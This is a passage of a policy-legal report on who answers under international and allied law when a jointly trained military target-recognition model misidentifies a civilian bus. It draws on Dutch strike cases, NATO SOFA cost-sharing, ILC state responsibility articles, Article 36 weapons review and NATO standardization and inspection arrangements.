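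An earlier Dutch case suggests that the state cannot count on winning just because the evidence is unavailable. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound in the Chora district of Afghanistan. The state lost in the same court because it had not shown concretely enough what information could have led a reasonable commander to treat the compound as a military target, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch bombing of quala during battle for Chora deemed unlawful* (2022). Prakken d'Oliveira is the claimants' law firm, but its account quotes the judgment. Bamnios's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* adds that the court ordered compensation.

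State C, which struck the bus in the earlier example, could be in the same position. If a court asked why C's crew had believed the label, C might need training records from A and test results from B, and either state could refuse to release them.

### Mosul and the letters of intent

In March 2026 the Netherlands accepted that another of its strikes had killed civilians. Ten years earlier, its F-16s had killed seven civilians when they bombed a building at the University of Mosul that American intelligence had identified as an ISIS site.

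Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* describes the ministry's investigation into the bombing of a building that ISIS members had used. The ISIS members had apparently left by then, and two families were moving out when the bombs fell. Nobody had updated the intelligence for seven weeks, but that was within the coalition's limit, which remains secret.

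This time the state that deployed the pilots bore the cost of its ally's mistake. The ministry offered compensation to the next of kin, even though the pilots had received incorrect intelligence from the United States, according to the families' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*.

Central Command still calls the allegation "non-credible". The monitoring group Airwars raised it with the Americans in 2017. The Americans dismissed it for lack of information, so the Dutch heard nothing until journalists published the story in 2023. The Dutch investigators therefore recommended agreements under which coalition partners would tell the Netherlands directly about every report of possible civilian casualties from Dutch weapons.

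The government was already planning something similar. In March 2025 it announced that it would seek letters of intent from the countries with which it regularly operates. These would settle some questions about protecting civilians before a coalition forms, including how partners report casualties. States generally use such letters to record their intentions without binding themselves. The letters would not necessarily let the Dutch see an ally's sources, and Brekelmans conceded that countries outside the Five Eyes would probably keep relying on others for intelligence.

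Changes within the Dutch armed forces may matter more. Since July 2020, red card holders have had more explicit instructions to ask for information about risks to civilians. The ministry has also promised to include legal and intelligence expertise in its procedure for approving targets for every strike. A letter of intent for a shared model could include a duty to report suspected misidentifications to all partners and to keep old versions and updates for an agreed time. It could also require an index of what is kept, since the Dutch had kept the Hawija video but could not find it.

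### Suing a state that only helped

Dutch pilots dropped the bombs in Hawija, Mosul and Chora. Victims find it harder to sue a state for supporting an ally's strike, as the Varvarin case in Germany shows.

On 30 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, allied aircraft attacked a bridge in the Serbian town of Varvarin and killed ten people. No German aircraft took part in the attack, but survivors and relatives sued Germany, arguing that it had supported the operation and failed to veto the target. They lost at every level. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice held that international law gave individuals no right to claim damages from Germany. It also found no culpable breach of duty by German personnel, who had not known the details of the attack. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the case in 2013.

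Dutch judges, too, have been cautious about supporting roles, in a case about arms exports. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, and several other groups asked the courts to stop Dutch military exports to Israel. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dutch Court of Appeal Recognizes a Serious Risk of Genocide in Gaza* (2025) reports that the appeal court in The Hague accepted that the risk of genocide in Gaza was plausible but rejected every specific demand. According to DutchNews.nl's *Court throws out lawsuit aiming to stop arms exports to Israel* (2025), the court reasoned that judges should not, in principle, prescribe which measures the state must take. The ruling is of little help on compensation, because these claimants wanted to change future policy, whereas the Varvarin families sought damages for a past attack.

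Like Germany at Varvarin, B in the bus example supplied something useful, did not fire and knew nothing about the particular strike. On these precedents the bereaved families would do better to sue C, even if B's mislabelled photographs caused the error. An important difference is that B's annotators would have made the mistake themselves, whereas the German personnel had not caused the one at Varvarin, if there was one. Neither court has had to decide a case in which the supporting state caused the error.

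### Splitting the bill inside NATO

Article VIII of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, a 1951 treaty on one member's forces in another's territory, sets a formula for sharing the cost of some accidents. If a visiting army's lorry knocks down a farmer's wall, the farmer claims against his own government under the rules for claims against its own army. That government pays him and recovers part of the money from the visiting army's government.

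| Who caused the damage | Host state pays | Visiting states pay |
|---|---|---|
| One visiting force | 25% | 75% |
| The host's force and one visiting force | 50% | 50% |
| Two visiting forces | 20% | 40% each |
| Three visiting forces | About 14% | About 29% each |

The last two rows follow from a rule that a host whose forces were not involved pays half as much as each visitor. The same shares apply when several forces were involved and nobody can establish which of them did the damage. Suppose A, B and C are exercising in a fourth member state, and one of their drones wrecks a barn worth €70,000, but nobody can tell whose drone it was. Each of the three pays €20,000 and the host pays €10,000.

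This is attractive for a jointly trained model because the farmer gets his money without waiting for an investigation. It would be harder to apply if everyone knew that C's drone had hit the barn and disputed only whose training data were to blame. A and B could argue that their armed forces had not caused the damage, in which case C would owe 75 per cent as the only visiting state responsible. The drafters had vehicles, ships and aircraft in mind, and the article does not mention anything like a contribution to another state's software.

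A more basic limit is that the formula covers only damage to third parties in the territory of a member state hosting allied forces, so it would not have helped anyone in Hawija or Mosul. Another article excludes war damage from the claims procedure if the alliance is fighting under the North Atlantic Treaty, even on a member's own soil. Australia is not a party to the agreement, so it would cover the American participants in an AUKUS trial in Wiltshire but not the Australians.

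Under Article VIII, members also waive claims against each other for the death or injury of service personnel on duty, and for much of the damage to their military property. If C's drone damaged B's lorry during a NATO exercise after misclassifying it as an enemy vehicle, B would probably have to bear the loss.

### Why a caveat cannot reach inside a model

Some coalition practices would carry over easily to a shared model. C could forbid its crews to act on the recogniser's labels inside towns, or require a second source before they strike anything the size of a bus. It could give one of its officers a red card over new versions and refuse to install any that had not passed its own tests. After Mosul, it might set an expiry date, so that crews stopped using a version if nobody had tested it on recent images.

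All these restrictions apply to C's use of the finished model. C might also want to keep one partner's influence out of the model, which a caveat cannot do. Suppose B, like the United States, treats oil tankers that finance the enemy as military objectives, and C considers them civilian. B's annotators mark tankers as military vehicles, in good faith and in line with B's law. If the model's label is "oil tanker", C can tell its crews to leave tankers alone. If the label is only "military vehicle", the crews cannot tell which of those vehicles meet C's definition of military and which meet only B's.

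C also cannot keep what the model learned from B about troop carriers and drop what it learned about tankers. In the earlier worked example, three states' updates moved a single weight from 0.50 to 0.543, and nobody can use C's part of that number while switching off B's. If A has kept the latest round's updates, it can recalculate the average without B's. But B's earlier updates helped set the weights from which A and C started every later round, so removing B's influence altogether could mean training again from the beginning.

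B may also want a caveat, since its parliament might allow the use of its images for surveillance but not for air strikes. B can refuse to contribute, or set conditions on how everyone uses the whole model. But once C has a copy, B has to trust C to keep to those conditions. B cannot use the red card, which belongs to states whose aircraft or personnel take part in a strike. C is unlikely to give B a veto over all its operations in return for 30 per cent of the training images.

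In *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a research topic proposed for Air University, the US Air Force staff asks what determines the "nationality" of an autonomous system, and how coalitions can combine different national rules of engagement with automated decisions at machine speed. Joint training makes nationality harder to determine, because an aircraft may belong to one state while the software that chooses its targets comes from three.

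The case also differs from Hawija in what one ally could tell another. An American officer with permission could have told the Dutch the CIA's concern in one sentence. B may have nothing comparable to disclose, because its annotators do not know that they have mislabelled the buses. Greater openness between allies would therefore help less than it might have in 2015.

However, C can test a model in a way that the Dutch could never have tested the intelligence on Hawija. It can run the recogniser on thousands of photographs of buses before any aircraft takes off, and repeat the test with every new version. It has to do this early because its crew might have only a few seconds to accept or reject a label, whereas the Dutch red card holders considered Hawija before the aircraft left. If C wants its lawyer and intelligence officer to have a real say, it needs to involve them when it decides whether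 to install a version.

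## Which states are responsible under international law

Suppose the passengers on the bus came from a fourth state, D, whose government brings a claim. For each partner it accuses, D has to show that some conduct was attributable to that state and broke an obligation binding on it. A breach can make a state responsible even if nobody was hurt.

These rules come mainly from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 but did not turn them into a treaty. Lawyers generally treat them as a statement of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

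As a basic principle, each state answers for its own conduct. A court would look separately at B's labelling, A's merging of the updates and C's strike, even if the three states think of the recogniser as joint work.

### Whose conduct counts

Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, which include ministries, civil servants and soldiers, whatever their rank. The article covers C's crew, the engineers who run A's server and the corporals who label photographs for B. Article 7 extends the rule to organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders. If one of B's corporals, acting in his official capacity, deliberately labelled buses as troop carriers, that would still be B's conduct. If an enemy hacker changed the labels, D would have to argue that B had a duty to protect them and failed to do so.

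Allies often lend each other staff. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct is attributed to the borrowing state alone, but only under strict conditions. Suppose A sends two engineers to C's headquarters to retrain the recogniser. Their work counts as C's only if they exercise C's governmental authority under C's exclusive direction and control. If they still take instructions from A, they remain A's organs. Most coalition personnel are probably in that position, as the Dutch troops were in the *Jaloud* case.

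Companies do much of the work on military AI and are not normally organs of a state. Article 8 attributes their conduct to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. This would probably apply to a firm that labels B's photographs to B's specification. If a firm instead develops a recogniser on its own account and sells it to B, its programming errors would not be B's conduct. B's decision to buy the recogniser would still be B's conduct, and B would have its own duty to check it.

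### From the operator back to the developer

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, finds attribution for military AI harder than some lawyers do. They consider it settled because the people who use the AI belong to the armed forces. She points out that the law of state responsibility deals only with what human beings do or fail to do. If software sifts more data than anyone could read, and a crew has seconds to approve its suggestion, the crew may have had no real influence on the outcome. Basing the state's responsibility on what the crew did is then rather artificial.

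Boutin looks for the people who had influence over the outcome. When an operator can see the target himself and uses the software as an aid, Boutin needs to consider only his conduct. With an air defence system in automatic mode, the operator can abort an attack but has little time and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin looks to the commanders and officials who decided to switch the system on and set its limits.

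Systems that recommend targets fall in between. If the operator had only superficial control, Boutin would base responsibility on the decision to adopt the system, since the people who chose it had time to ask about its weaknesses. Future systems may be so independent that no human decision seems closely connected to the harm. A court could perhaps treat such a system as an agent of the state under Article 8, but Boutin dislikes the idea because it suggests that software is a legal person.

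She concludes that state responsibility leaves no gap, because the relevant conduct has moved from operators to the people who develop, buy and deploy the systems, and those people also act for a state.

Looking behind the crew to earlier decisions changes little if one state does everything, because its pilots and its procurement officials are equally its organs. It matters more for a jointly trained model. A court that looks behind C's crew finds C's decision to install the new version, A's decision to release it, and B's labelling. Boutin's coalition examples concern a state that gives an ally suggested targets or tolerates an ally's faulty system. She does not discuss states that train a model together. Her reasoning, if applied to them, would bring more states into the case without establishing that any of them had acted unlawfully.

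### An error that breaks no rule

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives and requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is one. Courts and military manuals tend to apply the standard of what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. On that view, an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the law, even if it kills many people. The United States made a similar argument after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree, although that dispute was about the right to use force in self-defence.

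Suppose C had tested the model on thousands of photographs of buses and it had done well. C's crew also looked at the image themselves, but an unusual combination of dust and light fooled both them and the model. In that case, A, B and C may all have broken no rule. If C had never tested the model on buses, D's case would be much stronger.

Boutin accepts that a state is not responsible for damage it causes without violating international law. Her claim that there is no gap therefore means that a court can always connect the use of military AI to a state's conduct, but victims may still have no state to claim from. Strict liability, which makes a state pay for harm however careful it was, would help them, but Boutin notes that it would require new rules. Governments can also pay without admitting liability, as the Netherlands did in Hawija.

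D could also rely on Boutin's view that a state can break its obligations while developing a system, before anyone uses it. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect them and to ensure respect for them. She reads this as a duty to train military AI in line with the law, and to abandon or redesign a system that cannot comply. A court might accept that C's crew acted reasonably and still find that A broke this duty by releasing a version that had failed A's own tests.

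B's position is less certain. A few wrong labels among a hundred thousand would hardly be a breach, but a careless instruction to label every bus in the sector as a troop carrier might be. No international court seems to have decided a case about training data, so the threshold for a breach is unsettled, and allied policy documents do not set one. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares the American, British and NATO principles, all of which call for reliable systems. They are guidance without legal force, though Liivoja thinks such principles might help in interpreting existing law.

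Even fewer people would be criminally liable, because a court generally has to find a guilty state of mind to convict someone of a war crime, whereas a state can be responsible without anybody having meant harm. An annotator who mistook a bus for a troop carrier would not be a war criminal, nor would a pilot who reasonably believed the label. A pilot who fired knowing that the vehicle was a civilian bus could be prosecuted, and C would also be responsible, because one kind of responsibility does not exclude the other.

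### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets a duty specific to new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The treaty binds most NATO members, as well as Australia and Ukraine. The United States is not a party, although its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Of the AUKUS partners, only Australia and the United Kingdom have a treaty obligation to carry out the review. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on all states.

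Boutin argues that a program that labels vehicles can be a "means or method of warfare" even though it is not itself a weapon. The term would then cover software that only recommends targets. A government might object to applying it to software like the sonobuoy analysis on the Australian P-8A, since the air force describes that analysis as a helper.

Each state reviews a weapon against the rules that bind that state. C can use A's test results, but it cannot simply adopt A's legal conclusion, especially if A accepts targets that C considers civilian. Boutin adds that a state acquiring technology must seek information from the supplier and run its own tests, even if the system is secret or complex. B may also need to review the recogniser, even if it never intends to use it, because Article 36 covers development as well as adoption.

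Article 36 does not define how much a weapon has to change before it counts as a new one, so it is unclear whether joint retraining creates a new weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after a modification, which would seem to include retraining. But if every round of training required a full legal review, the partners could not retrain models while drones were in the air, as they did at Upavon.

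As a workable compromise, the lawyers could approve the recogniser for stated uses and set fixed tests, with minimum results, for later versions. The original review would then cover any ordinary retrained version that passed. A new type of target, a different sensor or a change from advising crews to guiding missiles would require another review.

Article 36 sets no minimum test results, so the lawyers would have to choose them. If the recogniser mislabels one civilian bus in 200 as a troop carrier, that might be tolerable when an analyst then examines the vehicle for ten minutes, but quite unacceptable when the drone attacks by itself.

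### Helping an ally that breaks the law

A and B might also be responsible for assisting C. Under Article 16, D would have to show that the helper knew the circumstances that made C's strike unlawful, and that the strike would have been unlawful if the helper had carried it out. According to the Commission's commentary, the help must also have contributed significantly to the strike, though it need not have been essential, and the helper must have intended to facilitate the strike.

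The requirement of intent appears only in the commentary, and it would protect almost any partner that trained a model in good faith. B's ministry, for example, sent its labels because it wanted the recogniser to work. Even without that requirement, B would probably not be responsible, because it knew nothing about the bus or the mistake in its labels.

Boutin describes a state that supplies suggested targets to an ally, which attacks them without adequate human checks. The supplier can become responsible once it learns what is happening, for instance because the same mistakes keep recurring, even if it did not know at the start. Similarly, if C hit three buses in a month and told A about each one, A could hardly keep sending out the same version of the model and claim ignorance when C hit a fourth.

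Article 16 applies only if the act would also be unlawful for the helping state, which matters when allies are parties to different treaties. If C had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, D could not use Article 16 to hold the United States responsible for assisting that violation, because the Convention does not bind the United States. D would have to rely on a rule that bound both C and the United States, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

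A partner that discovers a fault and tells nobody may face a separate claim that does not depend on its having helped anyone. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them and held that it should have warned the ships. If A's engineers learned that the new version confused buses with troop carriers and told nobody, D could argue that A had failed in a similar duty. The comparison is imperfect because Albania's duty concerned dangers in its own waters, so D would need another rule that obliged A to warn C, perhaps the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions.

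### Proposals for shared responsibility

Law that examines each state separately does not fit joint training very well. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont, Ahlborn and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020), which Boutin helped draft, proposes rules for cases with several wrongdoers. The principles are not binding and mix existing law with proposals, though the commentary points out where they depart from the Commission.

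They concentrate on indivisible injury, which is harm that several states contributed to and that cannot be divided among them. The deaths on the bus are an example, because D cannot attribute ten of them to B's labels and the rest to C's missile.

B's bad labels and C's failure to test may together have produced a strike that neither would have produced alone. Alternatively, A's renaming rule may have turned "bus" into "troop transport" when B's annotators had already made the same mistake, so that either error would have been enough to cause the strike. A and B could then each truthfully say that the strike would have happened without its own error, and a court that applied only that test would excuse both. The drafters avoid this result by treating each sufficient contribution as a cause.

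Each state must still have broken a rule. Lawful conduct does not become unlawful because it combines with somebody else's breach, so if B labelled its images carefully and got a few wrong, it shares no responsibility for the deaths. Beyond that, the proposals are a good deal more favourable to D than the Commission's articles:

| Question | International Law Commission | Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|
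| What must a state that helps know? | The circumstances of the wrongful act | It is enough that it should have known them |
| Must it intend to help the wrongful act? | Yes, according to the commentary | No |
| Is there a separate rule for states pursuing a common goal? | No | Yes, on concerted action |
| Can the victim claim the whole loss from any one responsible state? | Not clearly settled | Yes, unless that state's contribution was negligible |
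| Can a state that pays recover money from the others? | Article 47 leaves any such right open | Yes |

The first row probably matters most for joint training. The drafters reason that states should not be able to plead ignorance when the information was available to them, and they cite human rights cases in support. But Article 16 does not mention what a state "should have known", although the Dutch government suggested including this kind of knowledge during the Commission's negotiations. A court that followed the Commission closely could find that A was careless in not testing B's update and still reject a claim that A had assisted C.

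The principle on concerted action could reach even further. It covers states that take part in a course of conduct to achieve agreed goals, even if the goals are lawful. The drafters' example is coalition bombing in Iraq, where some states dropped the bombs and others took part in decisions and planning. Three allies that agree to train a target recogniser easily fit that definition. D would not have to show that B's help was significant enough to count as assistance, although B's conduct would still have to have contributed to the deaths. The drafters acknowledge that international judgments on concerted action are rare, and a ministry's lawyers would probably call the principle a proposal rather than existing law.

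### Who pays, and how much

Article 47 lets an injured state invoke the responsibility of each state responsible for the same wrongful act, but the injured state cannot collect more in total than it lost. The article does not make clear whether the injured state could recover its full loss from just one of the responsible states.

Suppose a court finds that B and C both broke the law and puts D's loss at €9 million. Under the Guiding Principles, D could claim all of it from C, which could then seek a share from B. The principle on recourse contains no formula for the shares. Even with a formula, working out how much of the error came from B's labels would be partly a technical question.

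The drafters find some support in past cases. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ did not reduce Albania's compensation even though someone else had laid the mines. An arbitration over the Channel Tunnel supports the opposite view. The tribunal ruled in 2007 that France and the United Kingdom had both failed to keep order around the terminal at Coquelles, but it refused to accept that their duty to cooperate made each liable for everything.

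Nollkaemper (2018), in *The duality of shared responsibility*, wrote that joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any wrongdoer, was not part of general international law outside particular treaties. He also found it persuasive that such a system needs courts with compulsory jurisdiction, so that a state that has paid can sue the others. A year later, he and the other drafters said that they were not importing this doctrine from national law, though the result for D would be almost the same.

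National courts sometimes use probability to set a defendant's share of the loss. After the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, relatives sued the Netherlands over the deaths of some 350 men. Dutch peacekeepers had not allowed the men to stay in the UN compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed them. A district court held the state fully responsible. The appeal court estimated that the men would have had a 30 per cent chance of survival if the Dutch had acted lawfully, so it reduced the state's liability to 30 per cent of the loss. In 2019 the Supreme Court lowered the figure to 10 per cent. This was Dutch law, and according to the Guiding Principles there is no known equivalent in international law. If a court took the same approach to the bus, B might owe a small fraction of the loss, because C's crew might have fired even with correct labels.

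D might also have trouble getting a court to hear its case. Nollkaemper notes that international courts may decline a case if some of the responsible states are not parties to it. When Serbia sued several NATO members over the bombing of Yugoslavia, it had great difficulty identifying which of them had done what. A claimant in a case about training data would have even less evidence, since the allies would hold all the records.

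### The bus under three arrangements

The same mistake could lead to different claims depending on how the allies organise their work. Suppose B's annotators labelled buses carelessly, A's server merged the result and C's forces fired.

If A leads the programme, it tests each version and decides when to release it, and C installs each version it receives. C remains responsible for a strike that breaks the law. Trusting A is no excuse, because C has its own duties to check targets and test what it acquires. The decision to release the model is A's conduct, so D could argue that A failed to take reasonable care over a system it knew its allies would rely on. That claim would be strongest if only A could have found the fault, for example because it would not let C run tests. D would find it hardest to hold B responsible, since B neither released the model nor used it.

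The allies could instead set up a joint training centre that acts on behalf of all three. If the centre has no legal personality of its own, its conduct counts as the conduct of each state, so B could not defend itself by saying that an engineer from A had approved the version. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were in this position when they jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the land, and in 1992 the ICJ allowed the case to go ahead.

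But the centre only trains and releases the model. The strike would be C's conduct alone, unless the three states also carried it out together. The Guiding Principles give the example of two soldiers from different countries who jointly operate a tank and unlawfully kill a civilian. C's drone with an operator from A might be a modern equivalent.

If the centre is an international organisation with its own legal personality, it may be responsible in its own right, and its members can try to use this to avoid responsibility themselves. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights attributed failures to clear unexploded munitions in Kosovo to the United Nations alone. Nollkaemper criticises the court for not considering whether states shared the responsibility. Given that judgment, allies who wanted to make claims against them harder might set up their centre as an international organisation.

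Under separate national acceptance, A, B and C each test every version and decide whether to install it. This makes it easiest to tell who decided what. C's acceptance is C's conduct, and C cannot claim that it had no chance to find the fault. A and B are in a better position if they gave C accurate test results and warned it about known weaknesses. But C's negligence does not cancel a breach of their own, so a state that hid a failed test could still be responsible after C accepted the version.

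Separate acceptance is probably the best of these arrangements for a state in C's position, because it gives the state most likely to face a claim some power to prevent the accident. It is also the slowest, so a coalition that wants to retrain a model during a mission would need to agree in advance which tests C could run within minutes and which changes were large enough to wait for C's lawyers.

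### Why a partner might prefer not to know

Under a strict reading of Article 16, better verification could increase a state's legal exposure, which gives governments an incentive not to test. Suppose A could check whether B's update makes the recogniser worse at spotting buses. If A runs the test, finds a problem and releases the version anyway, D has a document showing what A knew, whereas without the test A can say that it was unaware of any fault.

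Unclear responsibility can also suit all the participants, though not the victims. Nollkaemper writes that states can spread tasks among so many participants that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. He recognises that states may sometimes cooperate only on this condition. Ministries may be more willing to join a training programme if its failures are hard to blame on them.

Boutin answers part of this problem by arguing that wilful blindness is no excuse when a state acquires military AI, because the state has a duty to ask questions and run tests. So if C skipped the bus test, the missing test is itself evidence of a breach, whereas a good result would help C show that its mistake was reasonable. The "should have known" standard would also make ignorance a weaker defence for A and B when D accuses them of helping C.

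The answer works less well for a partner that has arranged not to be able to find out. The Guiding Principles would hold a state to what it should have known when information was available to it. Under federated learning, A never sees B's photographs and may not have kept B's updates either. A could say, perhaps truthfully, that it agreed to this design to protect B's secrets. D would have to argue that building a target recogniser this way was itself careless, and existing cases offer little help with that argument.

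A's lawyers may also exaggerate the danger of testing. Knowing that the recogniser mislabels one bus in 200 is different from knowing that C is about to attack a particular bus unlawfully. If A sends C the test result and warns it not to rely on the model in towns, the result its lawyers feared becomes evidence that A took care. A is mainly at risk if it finds a serious fault and doesn't disclose it.

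The allies can reduce the incentive further by agreement. If A, B and C commit to running certain tests on every version and sending each other the results, a partner that skips a test breaks the agreement regardless of what it knew. They can also settle in advance how to divide any compensation. The Guiding Principles suggest that states would be more likely to do this if each faced a claim for the full amount. The agreement would bind only the three allies, so D could still claim against whichever of them had broken the law.

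## What military standards let allies verify

If A, B and C wanted common tests and records for their recogniser, they could build on NATO's existing arrangements. NATO members share standards for marking and exchanging data, and one member's inspectors routinely check suppliers on behalf of another. These arrangements were not designed for joint training, and they deal more with how a state handles data than with whether the data are correct.

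### How NATO agrees on a standard

A STANAG is a NATO standardization agreement, in which member states agree to apply a common standard so that their forces can work together. The technical rules are normally in a separate publication that the STANAG covers.

NATO (2022) set out the procedure in its directive on standardization documents. Anyone with an interest can propose a standard. Member states say whether they need it and can spare people to write it, and a working group drafts the text. Each state then works out what the draft would require of it, such as new equipment or changes to software, and sends a formal reply. It can ratify the standard, with or without reservations, and implement it now or later. It can also refuse to ratify, or decline to take part.

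Suppose a future STANAG required states to keep a shared model's training images for five years. B could ratify it with a reservation for images taken by its special forces. A and C would then know about the exception before they trained a model with B, which is useful even though B has promised less than they wanted.

If enough states ratify a standard and none objects, the NATO Standardization Office gives all members ten working days to raise a last objection, then publishes the standard. If a member objects, the standard goes back to the responsible committee. A fast track exists for urgent needs, but it also requires that no member objects.

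A state must implement a standard only to the extent that it commits to in its reply, and it may change that reply at any time. It reports its own progress through an online system. NATO's committees monitor the reports and can encourage a state that falls behind, but the directive provides them with no inspectors or penalties. The directive suggests questions a state might ask itself, including whether it has tested its implementation. B could therefore ratify a standard on training data, report that it had complied, and never show A or C any evidence.

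The standard takes effect inside a country through national orders. The US Department of the Air Force, for example, has an instruction on developing, ratifying and implementing such agreements. If B broke a STANAG, D would probably not have a claim for that reason alone, though D could cite the standard as a measure of what a careful state would have done.

A major change to a standard requires a new round of ratification, but the responsible committee can approve a minor one. Ratification by 32 governments would be too slow for a recogniser that needs a new category whenever the enemy fields a new type of vehicle. NATO's system would let the allies put the duty to use common categories in the ratified text and keep the list of categories in a supporting catalogue. Australia and Ukraine, as non-members, do not ratify STANAGs, but NATO can invite them to apply the standards.

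### What a security label shows

NATO's labelling standards cover confidentiality labels, which show how secret a file is and who may see it, rather than training labels such as "bus".

STANAG 4774 gives confidentiality labels a common format, so that one ally's computers can read and enforce another's markings. STANAG 5636 covers more general metadata, meaning information about a file. According to NATO, data producers fill in a common set of descriptive fields, partly modelled on civilian cataloguing standards, so that others can find the file by searching. STANAG 4778 covers how to bind the metadata to the file.

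NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the publication behind STANAG 4778, provides a way to describe binding mechanisms "of various types and strengths". A weak one might only record that a label belongs to a photograph, so somebody could replace the photograph without leaving a trace. If a cryptographic signature covers both, the recipient can detect any later change to either by checking the signature. An alliance that wants to detect tampering therefore has to specify a strong mechanism, because following STANAG 4778 does not by itself guarantee one.

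Suppose B sends A 10,000 photographs with strongly bound metadata, and A's check succeeds. A then knows that nobody has altered the photographs or the metadata since the holder of B's signing key bound them together. A still does not know whether the vehicles are labelled correctly, whether B took the pictures where it says it did, or whether they are typical of B's sector. The signature would be valid even if someone had mistakenly labelled every bus as a troop carrier before B signed.

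ACP 240, a data-security publication of the Five Eyes allies, is designed to let owners control a file after they share it. The file is sent encrypted, with rules on who may open it, and the recipient's software must get a key to open it. If B no longer wanted to share some photographs, it could refuse further keys. That would protect photographs nobody had opened yet, but it would not remove anything the recogniser had learned from those already opened.

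When A averages three updates, each with a different confidentiality label, someone also has to decide how secret the result is. Applying the strictest label is cautious, but it might prevent C from loading the recogniser onto a cheap drone that could crash behind enemy lines.

### Relying on another country's inspectors

STANAG 4107 deals with quality more directly. When one NATO member buys defence equipment from a company in another, it can ask that company's government to check the work. Ukraine adopted the current edition as a national military standard in October 2025, and the Ministry of Defence's *NATO Mutual Government Quality Assurance (GQA) Process* (2025) reproduces the text.

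Suppose C hires a company in B to label drone footage. C first writes down what might go wrong and, if it can, why. For example, annotators might confuse buses with troop carriers because the company trains them for only a day. If C doesn't know enough to identify the risks, it can ask B's inspectors to look for them. Under the standard, a lack of information may itself be the risk.

B has five working days to acknowledge the request and normally 20 to answer. B can accept all or part of the request, or none of it, although it should refuse only in exceptional cases. C may suggest methods but cannot impose them. B's inspector decides what to examine, reviews the company's quality procedures and carries out the planned checks. The inspector tells the company to correct any defects and verifies that the corrections worked.

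The process can end with two signatures. The company certifies that its product meets the contract, apart from any exceptions C has approved. B's inspector also signs a statement that he carried out the planned checks, if C has requested one. His signature does not mean that he inspected every item, that he accepted the product for C, or that anyone has certified the product as safe to use, so C cannot treat it as proof that all the labels are right.

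C decides whether to accept the labels. It can let the inspector approve small departures from the specification, but anything likely to affect safety or performance goes back to C. If B refuses the request or accepts only part of it, C may send its own people to the company, and B's inspector has the right to accompany them. A joint training agreement could usefully copy this rule, so that B's refusal to check something doesn't stop C from checking it.

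STANAG 4107 is hard to use for a shared model mainly because its process begins with a contract. B's corporals are not suppliers to C, so the STANAG gives C no right to have anyone inspect their work. The allies would have to write a similar right into their training agreement. They would also need to change the rule on records. Unless the two governments agree otherwise, inspectors must keep records at least until the contract ends, but a labelling contract may last six months and the model could still be in use years later.

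NATO also limits the mutual service to its members and agencies, although it recommends the same procedure for separate agreements with other countries. Ukraine can therefore apply the standard at home but is not entitled to the service, and Australia would need its own agreement. Terms differ even among members. The United States ratified STANAG 4107 with reservations, according to *246.406 Foreign governments*, a section of American defence procurement guidance. The section still requires US agencies to follow the agreement when they ask an ally for inspections.

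### How allies program the F-35

The F-35 fighter is a closer comparison, because several countries help to produce the mission data files that their aircraft use to recognise threats such as radars and surface-to-air missiles. An error in these files could lead a pilot to overlook a missile battery or mistake one type for another. Unlike the recogniser's weights, though, a mission data file presumably has an entry for each radar, so an engineer can look up the faulty entry and correct it.

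The United States keeps most of this work on its own territory. According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex*, American policy does not let the other countries run independent tests outside the continental United States, and some tasks are open only to US citizens. The supported countries pay the whole cost. They work in laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with staffing that varies a good deal:

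| Laboratory | Foreign military staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| Other F-35 customers | None listed | 40 |

Canada has since sent its first officers, who began work well before the first Canadian F-35 was due. King reported in *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team* that Canada planned to have more than 20 people there eventually. C could likewise send two or three engineers to A's training centre a year before installing the recogniser.

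The three-country laboratory is now 80 Squadron, which develops, verifies and validates the files for all three air forces, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*. Italy has produced a file of its own. In the laboratory tests that Aronson describes in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, simulators feed threat signals into the aircraft's real electronic warfare equipment while staff watch what a pilot would see and computers record the data. Italy's forces would then load the file onto their aircraft, try it in the field and bring their findings back to Florida.

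For the recogniser, the equivalent would be a test centre at A's headquarters where C's staff could run their own photographs of buses through the real drone software. C would learn far more than from a report by A. But A would still own the building and the equipment, and could limit which tests C ran.

The two precedents divide the work as follows:

| | Inspections under STANAG 4107 | F-35 mission data |
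|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | An inspector from the supplier's country | Staff from the country using the file, alongside Americans, and then that country's own forces in the field |
| Who signs? | The company, for the product. The inspector, if asked, for having done the checks | The public descriptions do not say |
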